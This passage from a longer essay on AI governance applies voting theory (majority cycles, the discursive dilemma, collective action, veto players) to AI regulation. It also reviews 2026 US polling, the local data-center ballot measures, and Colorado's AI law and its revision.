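Y beats X because the supporters of retraining and of safety research both gain. Z beats Y with the votes of those who want a better grid or more safety research, and X beats Z with the votes of those who want retraining or a better grid. Any way of dividing the money, including an equal split, can be beaten, because it gives something to at least one cause, and the other two groups can outvote that cause's supporters and share its money.

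The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in the 1970s that a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other in the standard model, where policies differ on two or more dimensions and voters prefer policies closer to their ideal. The exception is when those ideals happen to balance in a very precise way. Someone who controlled the agenda could therefore, in principle, get whatever she wanted by majority vote, but she would need to know everyone's preferences, and the voters would have to decide each vote without thinking ahead.

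Legislatures can limit the risk of incoherent decisions by voting on one issue at a time. If people's views on safety rules don't depend on what happens to electricity prices, each issue can have its own range of positions and its own median. But somebody still has to decide which issues to put in the same vote. If the moratorium on state AI laws had stayed in the 2025 budget bill, it could have become law with the votes of senators who mainly cared about the rest of the budget. When the Senate voted on it separately, only one senator voted to keep it.

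### Contradictory majorities

Dividing a decision into separate votes can cause a different kind of incoherence. Suppose voters must judge whether the risk from frontier AI is grave, whether licensing would reduce it, and whether the government should therefore license developers. They all accept that licensing is right if and only if the risk is grave and licensing would reduce it. Omar's group replaces Nina's. Omar thinks the risk is grave, but he expects developers to escape a licensing law by moving abroad. Dale thinks licensing would reduce the risk but doesn't consider the risk grave.

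| | The risk is grave | Licensing would reduce it | So license |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's group | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dale's group | No | Yes | No |
| Omar's group | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each group is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion. A government that followed the majority on every question would have to accept that there is a grave danger and that it has a remedy, but refuse to use the remedy.

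Legal scholars first noticed the problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call the general version a discursive dilemma. In their example, three employees must decide whether to give up a pay raise to pay for a safety device. They would do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these claims, so every claim has a two-to-one majority but all three employees vote against the device. If voters also had to judge whether the cost of licensing was bearable, a majority could likewise accept every claim in favor of licensing even though no voter supported it.

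Majority decisions can contradict each other even when the votes are months or years apart. List and Pettit imagine a party that promises in January to lower taxes, promises in June to spend more on defense, and must decide in September whether to cut spending elsewhere. Congress could likewise vote to speed up the release of American models one year and require months of testing the next. A different majority might support each law, and the regulator would have to deal with the contradiction.

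List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They consider any procedure that turns people's judgments on connected statements into group judgments. They require the procedure to work for every combination of judgments that individuals could rationally hold, to treat all people alike, and to treat all statements alike, so that the group's judgment on each statement depends only on who accepts it. They also require the group's judgments to be complete (it accepts each statement or its negation), consistent (it never accepts both) and deductively closed (it accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted). No procedure can meet all these conditions if the statements include two independent claims, the claim that both are true, and the negations of these claims.

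The licensing example shows why. If the procedure treats all people equally and all statements equally, then whether the country accepts a statement can depend only on how many people accept it. "The risk is grave", "licensing would reduce it" and "do not license" each have the support of two groups out of three, so the country must accept all of them or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "license", which implies that the risk is grave, a statement it did not accept. List and Pettit extend the proof to groups of any size.

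A group can avoid this inconsistency by giving up one of the requirements. It could stop treating all statements alike, vote only on the premises, and let them determine the conclusion. The country in the example would then adopt licensing even though two-thirds of its voters oppose it. Voters would also have to agree on which statements are the premises, which may be difficult if Omar is surer that licensing is a mistake than he is of anything else. If the country instead voted only on the conclusion, it would get the policy most people want but no common set of reasons for it, much like the incompletely theorized agreements Sunstein describes.

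Another possibility is to give some people's judgments more weight, by letting an agency or a court resolve contradictions, perhaps subject to appeal. This arrangement is familiar, but it gives up political equality on the questions where the majority's judgments contradict each other. Many of the people best qualified to serve on such a body have also worked for the companies it would regulate.

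The group could also require a larger majority to accept a statement. List and Pettit report that contradictions can't arise if acceptance requires a share of votes greater than (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of statements, counting a statement and its negation as one. With three statements, acceptance takes more than two-thirds of the votes, and with ten it takes more than 90%. But the group will then often decide nothing. In the example, none of the majorities is large enough, so the country would take no position on licensing. In practice, the developers would carry on without licenses, which Ruth would see as little different from a defeat.

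Finally, people's judgments might converge. Majority decisions will be coherent if one can line people up so that, for every statement, those who accept it are all on one side and those who reject it are on the other. The group then adopts the judgments of the person in the middle. This would happen if Omar's group became convinced that licensing works, because it would then agree with Ruth's group on everything. But no procedure can guarantee that Omar's group will change its mind.

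### How often majorities are incoherent

The political scientist William Riker argued in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that if the outcome of a vote can depend on the voting rule or the order of the votes, it is meaningless to call that outcome the will of the people. Mackie replied in *Democracy Defended* that majority cycles are rare in practice.

If people ranked options at random, some cycles would arise. Three voters can rank three options in 216 ways, and 12 of these, or about 6%, produce a cycle. The share rises with more voters and more options. But people don't rank options at random, and the elections Todd and Volić examined support Mackie. Of those 1,936 elections, 16, or less than 1%, had no Condorcet winner. They included 2 of the 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States and 14 of the 1,070 Scottish council elections. All 328 Australian elections had a Condorcet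 winner.

One exception was the 2022 race for an Oakland school board seat. Head to head, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Hutchinson won the seat under instant runoff. In cases like this, Riker has a point that the winner can depend on the voting rule. Todd and Volić compared their own counting method with three established ones in the 16 elections without a Condorcet winner, and all four produced the same winner in only six.

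These were elections of candidates, whom voters can often place on a familiar line from left to right. Policies may be harder to arrange. Todd and Volić also looked at 22,309 internet polls on many subjects, which generally had more options and far fewer voters, and about 26% of them had no Condorcet winner. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found an outright Condorcet winner in 86% of a collection that also treats sports results and rankings of cities as elections, but in only 37% of the city rankings. Some of these failures are ties rather than cycles, since in another 8% of the whole collection at least one option tied with some others but lost to none. Even so, Mackie's reply seems safer for party politics than for unfamiliar choices with many options.

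Riker accepted that voters who saw an issue along one common dimension would avoid cycles, but he expected this only on minor issues. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) tested whether discussion could bring voters closer to seeing an issue this way. They used nine deliberative polls, in which researchers survey a random sample of the public, send participants balanced briefing materials, bring them together for a weekend to talk in small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. Each poll had between 132 and 343 participants, who ranked three to five options on each issue they discussed. The polls covered 13 issues in total, including how Texas utilities should meet demand for electricity, whether Australia should become a republic, and how towns around New Haven should share tax revenue.

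For each issue, the researchers looked for the line along which the most participants had single-peaked rankings, and they used the share of participants who fitted it as the score. For rankings without ties, the score can't fall below about 0.67 with three options, 0.33 with four or 0.13 with five, so scores for issues with different numbers of options aren't directly comparable. List and colleagues also grouped the issues by salience (how much an issue weighs in people's votes), which they judged by the attention each had already received. They also compared participants who knew more at the end of the weekend with those who knew less.

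| Salience | Issues | Average score before | Average change | Change among the better informed | Change among the less informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 0.49 | +0.14 | +0.21 | +0.13 |
| Moderate | 3 | 0.31 | +0.12 | +0.13 | +0.10 |
| High | 3 | 0.75 | −0.01 | +0.08 | −0.11 |

The last two columns cover only the ten issues with enough knowledge questions. The largest gain was on sharing tax revenue in New Haven, where the score rose from 0.52 to 0.80. In an experiment within that poll, half the participants discussed taxes first and the other half discussed the local airport first. In both groups, most or all of the gain on taxes came during the part of the weekend spent on taxes, so the discussion itself probably caused it.

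Participants' agreement on the best option rose on only 4 of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average. List and colleagues write that the more participants disagreed, the more "they come to agree about what they are disagreeing about".

The study is weaker evidence that discussion prevents cycles, because it found none even before the discussion. All 13 issues had a Condorcet winner both before and after, even where fewer than a quarter of the participants had rankings that fitted a common line. But the winning option changed on 8 of the 13 issues. In the Australian poll, the winner went from a republic with a directly elected president to one whose president parliament would appoint. People who had answered the first survey but skipped the weekend discussion still favored direct election when researchers interviewed them again.

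None of the 13 issues concerned AI, and Todd and Volić's public elections were for offices, so we can't tell from this evidence whether preferences about AI policy form a cycle. The Texas results may be the best guide. AI is now a prominent issue, but the choice between licensing and audits is probably about as obscure to most voters as electricity planning was to Texans, so discussion could help a lot. To find out, a pollster would have to ask the same people to rank licensing, audits and few rules, and to judge the premises behind each policy as well as the policy itself. Polls that ask only whether people support a single measure can't detect a cycle, because that requires the same people to compare every pair of options.

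## What the public already agrees on and where it divides

One pollster, the AI Policy Institute, came close to testing for a cycle. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports its June survey of 1,007 likely voters, which compared three policies two at a time. Mandatory safety standards for the most advanced models beat no regulation by 78% to 8%. Standards also beat a ban on more powerful systems that would last until research proved them safe, by 66% to 21%. The ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%. Standards beat both alternatives, so they are the Condorcet winner and there is no cycle. Few respondents can have shared Nina's first ranking, which put the middle option last, because only 8% chose no regulation over standards.

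The institute is an advocacy group, and it recruited respondents from online panels that people sign up for, so the exact figures are uncertain. But the narrowest of the three margins is 45 points, which is too wide for those problems to explain easily. A more serious limit is that "mandatory standards" could mean either licensing or audits, and the cycle among Ruth, Dale and Nina depended on a choice between those two. Voters seem able to choose coherently between regulating AI, banning more powerful versions of it and leaving it alone, but we don't yet know whether they could do the same with different kinds of regulation.

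### Aims that most people share

In polls throughout 2026, about six in ten Americans said AI was moving too quickly. In January, Fox News (2026) polled 1,005 registered voters and found that six in ten thought the use of AI was moving too quickly, while three in ten thought the pace was right. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% said "too quickly" and 19% said "about right" in February. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports 64% and 27% from an AP-NORC poll. Only Pew's published results include a "not sure" answer, which 16% of people chose. That option seems to have drawn people away from "about right" but not from "too quickly", so the majority who say "too quickly" probably isn't made up of people who would rather have said they didn't know.

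Most people also agree on what government should aim for. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed on both. In May, Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters whether regulation should prioritize protecting the public interest or promoting innovation. They chose the public interest by 80% to 19%, including 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans.

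People agree less about other aims. Only about half of the adults in the AP-NORC poll put great importance on promoting innovation, and slightly fewer on competing with China. Republicans cared more than Democrats about economic growth and foreign competition, while Democrats cared more about the environment. About three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans.

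People who want to prevent the same harm may disagree about how likely it is. In an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults, majorities in both parties saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. But 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction, and the parties were even further apart on economic inequality, at 66% and 36%. A law against AI-assisted hacking would therefore start with more agreement about the risk than a law to prevent extinction, although nearly everyone wants to prevent both.

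Some popular aims also conflict. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September poll of 2,051 adults, which found that most Americans want to slow AI down but most also think the United States must develop it faster than China does. Both can happen only if China slows down too. When the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to choose in April, a majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Republicans were less keen on regulation than Democrats, but more Republicans favored the stricter rules than opposed them.

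A larger experiment also made people weigh one aim against others. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Respondents saw pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms would be in charge, and whether the rules would be national or international. Because these features varied independently of respondents' views, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

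People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. This was roughly four times the effect of who would be in charge or at what level. The preference for safety appeared in all seven countries, although in China it was too small to rule out chance. Political ideology made no clear difference. The 12-point gap is much smaller than the 61-point gap in Fox's May poll. One likely reason is that people were weighing three features at once, so some accepted less emphasis on safety to get the regulator they wanted. Fox's question was also easier, since few people would say they oppose protecting the public interest.

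### Who should make the rules

Polls suggest that the public agrees on some instruments for governing AI as well as on aims, at least when the question describes the instruments in general terms. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, voters supported mandatory safety testing before release by 71% to 13%, with 72% support in each party. They also preferred mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%. In the October poll, two-thirds of adults, and 54% of Republicans, said the federal government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI.

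Such majorities can shrink once a policy's details are specified. The *Carnegie California AI Survey* (Klaus, Baldassare and colleagues, 2025) found that 69% of Californians would support policies to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI. Another 11% said it depended on the type of protection, which a real bill would have to specify. Support was 79% among Democrats and 58% among Republicans, a wider gap than the one on protecting the public interest.

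People are more divided over who should oversee AI. In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president, according to *Voters say go slow on AI development*. About one in ten wanted no regulation.

The industry came first in the December poll only because supporters of government split their votes among the states, Congress and the president. Together, those three received 61%, almost the same as the 62% in the AI Policy Institute's survey who preferred government-led standards to company-led ones. In Fox's May poll, voters could give several bodies a great deal of responsibility, and 54% gave it to the industry, 51% to the federal government and 39% to the states. Many voters must have chosen more than one, so they may accept shared authority more readily than the December poll suggests.

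The answers on federal preemption can support either side. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 16% of voters would bar states from regulating AI, 50% would let them do so until Congress passes a law, and 20% would let them set their own rules indefinitely. Fiefia could say that 70% want states to have authority now. Schruers could say that 66% would accept national rules in place of state ones, either now or once Congress acts. Both totals include the 50% in the middle, whose answer doesn't settle whether a weak federal law should override a stricter state law, the hardest question in the dispute.

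International coordination divides people more deeply. In Fox's May poll, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI regulation and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats favored coordination, and six in ten Republicans favored acting independently. The AI Policy Institute found 55% in favor and 26% against when it asked about coordinating on standards with "allies", a friendlier word than "other countries". But Lundgren and Tallberg's American respondents also had no clear preference between national and international rules. People in China preferred national rules, and those in the other five countries preferred international ones. Support for international rules was therefore weakest in the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI.

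Many Americans trust neither party to handle AI. When Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters in April which party would handle AI better, 51% said the Democrats and 46% the Republicans. In the October poll by ABC, the Post and Ipsos, 26% trusted the Democrats more, 19% trusted the Republicans more and 49% trusted neither. Evidently, many people who pick a party when asked to don't hold that preference strongly. Fox's January poll also found that 63% of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. So the public wants more regulation from a government it expects to regulate badly. People who already doubt the regulator will probably find it harder to accept decisions they dislike, even if they support its aims.

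### What a majority can hide

Some people agree with almost any statement a pollster reads to them, a tendency researchers call acquiescence bias. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) cites an estimate by the psychologist Jon Krosnick that puts the effect at around 10%. It could have inflated the most lopsided result in the AI Policy Institute's survey, in which 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, but subtracting ten points would still leave a large majority. A bigger problem is that the question didn't specify how the switch would work, so a company executive and a government official could each favor one as long as the other didn't control it.

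Poll results also depend on which answers people can choose. In the October poll, 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society and 42% said it was good. When Gallup (2026) let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, 52% chose that answer and only 39% said it does more harm. Many people who pick a side when given two choices may be near the middle.

Others may form an opinion only when the pollster calls. In Fox's December poll, 52% of voters rarely or never used AI, so many were judging a technology they had little experience of. In an experiment with 2,142 Americans, reported in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), people who read about AI's environmental benefits became less supportive of regulating it and more supportive of subsidies for AI-enabled technology. Some support for regulation must therefore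 depend on what people happen to have heard recently, since even information about the environment changed it. But this doesn't mean a good advertising campaign would eliminate the majority for regulation.

In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the question. National-security testing had 59% support, while standards had 78% when the only alternative was no regulation. Every version had a majority, so a legislator could reasonably conclude that voters want oversight, but not that 78% would support her bill.

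People can support a policy in one question and oppose it in another without being confused. The institute asked about banning data centers from the respondent's area. Respondents preferred a ban to allowing data centers with no rules for their AI systems, by 57% to 21%. But they preferred allowing data centers to a ban, by 47% to 38%, if the centers had to meet safety, security and transparency requirements and came with protections such as retraining for workers. A voter who switched was consistent if she liked regulated data centers best and unregulated ones least, a ranking that neither answer would show alone.

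Few of these questions include a downside of stricter rules. Those about China do, but it would affect the country as a whole, and a respondent can't easily judge what falling behind would mean for her. Pollsters didn't ask whether she would pay more for AI services, wait longer for a medical tool or give up a tax cut in return for stricter rules. Ruth might say yes to all three, but we can't infer that everyone who tells a pollster that safety comes first would do the same.

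Most voters also don't decide elections on AI. The 56% who called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote could have said the same about many other issues. When voters are asked for the single most important issue, almost none name AI. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) cites an October poll by the *New York Times* and Siena in which fewer than 1% of the electorate chose it, and a Gallup poll that ranked AI and data centers tenth out of eleven issues. In the AP Voter Poll, which surveyed about 80,000 people around the November election, about half of voters called government corruption and the cost of living crucial to their vote for Congress, a higher share than said so about AI data centers (Boston 25 News, 2026).

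Low salience helps explain why most voters can want regulation and still not get it. A senator whose supporters care mainly about prices may lose few of them by voting against an audit bill. But salience can rise quickly when AI affects people's own towns or household bills, as the votes on data centers showed.

### The data center ballots

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and 40 of the results favored new limits or requirements, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Chen's *Election results 2026* (2026) cites a count for the whole year by the election reference site Ballotpedia, in which 46 of 47 decided measures favored limits. The only win for developers in either count was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than a thousand people. Voters there rejected a requirement to hold public hearings before approving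 large industrial projects, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. Their decision made things easier for developers without approving a data center.

Some accounts exaggerate what the other 40 did. The title of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) is misleading, since no state voted as a whole and North Dakota's only measure was Harwood's. An analysis by survey researchers in Talking Points Memo (2026) lists an "outright ban on data center construction in Ohio" among the results, but Ohio had no statewide measure. It had 21 local ones in 18 communities, and the full list in WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) shows how much they varied. The vote shares below are unofficial counts that the county election boards had not yet confirmed.

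| What Ohio voters decided | Measures | Share favoring limits |
|---|---|---|
| To ban all data centers | 3 | 76% to 82% |
| To ban data centers above a power limit | 8 | 61% to 80% |
| To reverse the rezoning of land near a proposed site | 4 | At least 79% |
| To review zoning for "higher-impact development" | 2 | 53% and 60% |
| To require a citywide vote on large projects | 1 | 54.6% |
| To put conditions on tax incentives and limit noise | 1 | 87% |
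| To reject an agreement with a developer | 1 | 82% |
| To advise a village against allowing data centers | 1 | 87% |

The bans, which are the eleven measures in the first two rows, passed with an average of 73% of the vote. Seven of the eight power limits were set at 25 megawatts and the other at 7.5. Voters in two of the communities also recalled officials. Piqua recalled three city commissioners, who had approved a data center for Meta a year earlier, according to WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026). Urbana recalled its mayor.

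Elsewhere, a Kansas measure imposed a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and a Maine measure stopped construction for 180 days. Nationwide, 77% of the votes went against data centers, and citizens rather than officials started more than half of the measures, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

Many commentators took the results as a rejection of the AI industry. The vote in Trenton, Ohio, is good evidence for this, because voters there knew some of what they would be giving up. WVXU's *Trenton votes to ban data centers* (2026) reports that the city had promised a year without its general fund property tax, millions of dollars for local schools and a 30% discount at the YMCA if the data centers went ahead. The ban passed with 80% of the vote, even though a group funded by a developer and the state chamber of commerce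 campaigned against it. It allows data centers of up to 25 megawatts but excludes the kind that AI companies most want to build. It blocked a plan to annex land for a 1,000-megawatt Amazon facility and put a 250-megawatt one already under construction in doubt.

National polls suggest the same thing. In the October poll, 72% of Americans opposed a new data center in their community, and 66% opposed building new ones anywhere in the country. If people objected only to having one nearby, the second figure should be much lower. The AI Policy Institute's data center questions also suggest that AI itself matters to some opponents. Support for a local ban fell by 19 points when the questions added rules about AI systems and the workers they might replace, even though those rules did nothing about noise, water or electricity bills.

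The other reading is that these were mostly local decisions about land, power and water. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, reported in Talking Points Memo, 65% opposed having data centers in their communities. When opponents explained why in their own words, they mentioned the environment most often, in 28% of answers. Quality of life came up in 15%, broad distrust of AI and its industry in 13%, and utility costs in 10%. The National Law Review also finds that the measures focused on electricity, size, local incentives and residents' say over approvals. Cato defends communities' right to make these decisions, including to refuse a data center, but opposes turning local refusals into a national ban.

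The towns that voted weren't typical either. Measures tend to reach the ballot where a company has proposed a project and enough neighbors oppose it to gather the signatures. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites an Ohio Northern University poll in which 55% of Ohio adults opposed data centers in their communities and 57% supported legal restrictions and power limits on the largest ones. Both are majorities, but well below the 73% average for the local bans.

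The land-use reading better explains what the measures did and why most people supported them, but the industry reading is right that many voters distrusted the companies and wouldn't accept their offers. On either reading, residents of these towns agreed on a measure and had the power to adopt it. National polls can't establish both for audits or licensing. As in Sunstein's incompletely theorized agreements, residents may have supported the same measure for different reasons, since one might have wanted to slow AI down and her neighbor might have wanted a quiet street.

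That agreement covers little of AI governance. Trenton can block a building, but it can't decide how a company tests models it trains elsewhere. A ban might even move the project to a town that needs the money more, despite wanting the project less. Congress also can't tell from the results whether auditors should look for weapons risks or discrimination.

A statewide vote would better show how many people share the view, because it would include Ohioans with no data center planned nearby. The group Conserve Ohio wants to put a constitutional ban on data centers above 25 megawatts on the 2027 ballot. WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026) reports that the group had collected about 150,000 signatures by mid-November. High turnout in the governor's race has raised the number it needs from about 413,000 to more than 459,000.

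## Conflicting interests and organised influence

Conserve Ohio has to persuade hundreds of thousands of people to sign its petition, most of whom have little at stake, while a company planning a large data center in Ohio has a great deal at stake and can act on its own. Whether a majority gets the AI laws it wants depends partly on how well each side organizes.

### Who gains and who loses

AI and the rules for it affect many groups, and money could settle some of their conflicts better than others.

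| Group | What it could gain | What it could lose | Could money settle it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Sales, and one set of rules to follow | Time, compliance costs and trade secrets | Mostly |
| Businesses, schools and hospitals that use AI | Cheaper and faster decisions | Lawsuits over systems they didn't build | Mostly |
| Workers in exposed jobs | Easier work and perhaps higher pay | Wages and careers | Partly |
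| Consumers | Cheaper and better services | Jobs, loans or care that an AI system wrongly denies them | Partly |
| People near data centers | Tax revenue and construction work | Quiet, water and cheap electricity | Partly |
| Security agencies | New capabilities | Secrecy and a lead over rivals | Rarely |

Compensation works best when the loss can be measured in money, the losers are easy to identify and they trust the winners to pay. A higher electricity bill meets the first two conditions, and a law making data center owners pay their full energy costs would address the third. A translator who loses her job to AI is harder to compensate. She might struggle to prove that AI was the cause, and she may have valued the work as well as the wage. Economists sometimes count a change as an improvement if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, even if they never do, but this does not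 help losers who receive nothing.

Some people don't want to be compensated for giving way. Voters in Trenton turned down a tax holiday and money for their schools. Leon thinks equal treatment is a right, so he wouldn't accept a law that let lenders discriminate if they paid the applicants afterwards. Ruth's fear is an extreme case, since nobody would be left to receive the payment. A security agency that wants to keep a dangerous finding secret can't accept money for publishing it, because publication is irreversible. Conflicts like these need a rule that both sides can accept, or a vote.

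### Why small groups organize more easily

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why a small group can defeat a large one that has more at stake in total. Suppose a rule would cost ten AI developers $100 million each, or $1 billion in total, and save 100 million consumers $20 each, or $2 billion in total. Suppose also that either side could change the rule's chance of passing by 20 percentage points with a $10 million lobbying campaign.

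A single developer could expect to save $20 million (20% of $100 million) by paying for the whole campaign, so it would be worth doing even if the other nine contributed nothing. The consumers could pay for a campaign of the same size with ten cents each, and each would gain $4 on average (20% of $20). But each consumer controls only her own contribution, and if she gives $10, she buys a millionth of a campaign, which is worth 0.0004 cents to her. She would also get her $20 without contributing if the rule passed. If all the consumers reason this way, their campaign never starts.

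Olson thought large groups mostly overcome this problem by compelling people to join, as some unions have done, or by offering members something that outsiders can't get, such as insurance. His theory works less well for people who give out of conviction, such as donors to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), who probably don't expect a financial return.

### Why blocking a law is easier than passing one

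In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis considers what happens once a proposal reaches the government. A veto player is anyone who must agree before the law can change. Suppose we rate AI laws from 0, for no rules, to 10, for very strict ones, and current law is at 2. The House of Representatives wants a 7, the senators whose votes a bill needs want a 4, and the president wants a 3. Each accepts any bill that is closer to what they want than current law is. The House would accept anything above 2, the senators anything between 2 and 6, and the president anything between 2 and 4, so only a bill between 2 and 4 can pass.

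If the president wanted a 1 instead, no stricter bill could pass, however much the House wanted one. Adding a veto player can never make change easier, but it doesn't always make change harder. For example, a fourth player who wanted a 5 would accept everything the other three could agree on.

Vetoes protect whatever law is already in place, including a strict one. If current law were at 9, the original three players could agree only on a bill between 5 and 9, because the House would block anything laxer than 5. They would end up with a much stricter law than before, even with the same preferences, because they started with a stricter one.

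To pass Congress and become law, a bill usually needs the support of the House, 60 of 100 senators and the president. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* notes that this makes it much easier for a determined opponent to stop or dilute a bill than for supporters to pass one. An industry that likes the current law therefore needs only one well-placed ally to protect it. But AI companies that want federal preemption need a new law, so they face the same obstacles.

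### How large groups sometimes win

Olson's theory implies that laws like the Clean Air Act of 1970, which imposed large costs on car makers to benefit the public, should be rare. Yet Congress passed it almost unanimously. The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought such laws depend on a political entrepreneur, someone who organizes on others' behalf and often uses a scandal or a disaster to get their attention.

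An election also makes it easy to take part, since a voter who is already at the polls only has to mark the ballot. That helps explain the votes against data centers. These votes are an imperfect counterexample, though, because people who live next to a proposed site are themselves a small group with much at stake.

Politicians can also fear voters more than they value an industry's support. Popular Information's *Trump praises data centers* reports that President Trump has called data centers "fabulous", but a political committee tied to his main fundraising group sent a mailer attacking a Democrat in North Carolina for being open to them. The cryptocurrency industry has given Trump's main committee over $88 million, and two crypto companies spent $18 million lobbying Congress, but the bill the industry wanted failed to advance in the Senate in September by 49 votes to 50, according to Truthout's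 *The Tech Oligarchs Have Captured Washington*.

People within an industry may also disagree with each other. For *AI at the Brink* (2025), Carvão, Ancheva and Atir conducted 49 interviews, half with members of Congress and their staff and half with AI industry leaders. They identified six factions in the AI world, including accelerationists who want minimal oversight, supporters of open-source models, safety advocates and national security hawks. Even a single company can contain several of these factions. In Colorado, the organizations that build AI systems and those that use them disagreed about who should pay when a system discriminates.

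### Colorado's attempt to regulate AI

In 2024 Colorado passed Senate Bill 24-205, the country's first comprehensive state law on the use of AI in important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them or lend them money. The law addressed Leon's concern. Developers, who create AI systems, and deployers, who use them, would have to avoid discrimination by those systems. Deployers would also have to assess a system's likely effects, adopt a policy for managing its risks and explain its decisions.

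Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, signed the law reluctantly. Coltrain and Klamann report in *Colorado inches closer to new AI regulations* that it was broadly understood at the time that the law would force the parties to negotiate improvements. In Tsebelis's terms, Colorado had moved its current law towards the strict end before bargaining began, so those who wanted a laxer law would have to get others to agree.

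A task force of legislators, business representatives, advocates and academics made the first attempt to revise the law. In February 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025) found apparent consensus on only "a handful of relatively minor proposed changes". Members firmly disagreed about the duty to prevent discrimination, people's right to appeal, the exemption for deployers with fewer than 50 employees, and whether companies should get a chance to fix a violation before the state enforced the law. Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic senator who had sponsored the law, introduced a bill to revise it but withdrew the bill when few of the participants backed it.

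Polis called a special session that August. Unions and consumer groups supported Rodriguez's bill, which would have moved some of the burden from deployers to developers. Technology companies and schools supported a rival bill that would only have delayed the law. KUNC's *Democrats are finalizing deal on tweaks to Colorado’s first-in-the-nation law regulating AI* reports that Democrats changed a Senate committee's membership to get Rodriguez's bill through it by 4 votes to 3. A Democrat who voted against the bill complained of "every single little fiefdom of stakeholder groups that are fighting with each other".

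The talks broke down over joint and several liability, under which someone harmed by a discriminatory system could have collected the full damages from either the developer or the deployer. Legislators then postponed the law from February to June 30, 2026.

### The unanimous working group

In October 2025 Polis convened a second group, with 18 members from three blocs: developers, organizations that use AI, and labor and advocacy groups. The Denver Post's *For second time, Gov. Polis convenes group to rewrite Colorado’s AI regulations* (2025) notes that this format resembled one the Colorado Chamber of Commerce had proposed. The group included the Chamber, the Colorado Technology Association, a venture capital firm, the ACLU of Colorado, the Community Economic Defense Project, and representatives of hospitals and school districts.

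The group met in private, and no legislators took part. Representative Brianna Titone, a sponsor of the 2024 law, told StateScoop that this was deliberate because of open-meeting laws (*Colorado releases new AI Policy framework aimed revising the state’s 2024 law*).

On March 17, 2026, Polis announced that the group had unanimously agreed on a framework. But nearly every member had also voted for "targeted revisions", which could differ from member to member. Adam Burrows, the venture capitalist, was one of the few to support the draft as it stood.

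The framework settled the liability dispute by making developers and deployers each responsible for their own share of the fault. TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* describes the other main terms. The state attorney general alone would enforce the law, and companies would have 90 days to fix a violation without a penalty. People could ask for a human to review a decision, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

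Federal pressure grew while Colorado was negotiating. Trump's executive order of December 2025 had singled out the state's 2024 law, claiming it would require AI systems to alter truthful outputs. Government Technology's *Colorado AI Group Reveals Its Approved Policy Guidelines* found no such language in the law. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued to overturn the law on constitutional grounds, and the Justice Department joined the case in April. A federal court blocked enforcement on April 27, according to Scace's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (2026). The court did not rule on whether the law was constitutional, because the legislature would probably replace it.

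Legislators introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 1. The Senate passed it 34 to 1 and the House passed it 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14. The table is based on a comparison in Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026).

| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | New duty to avoid it | Existing discrimination laws apply |
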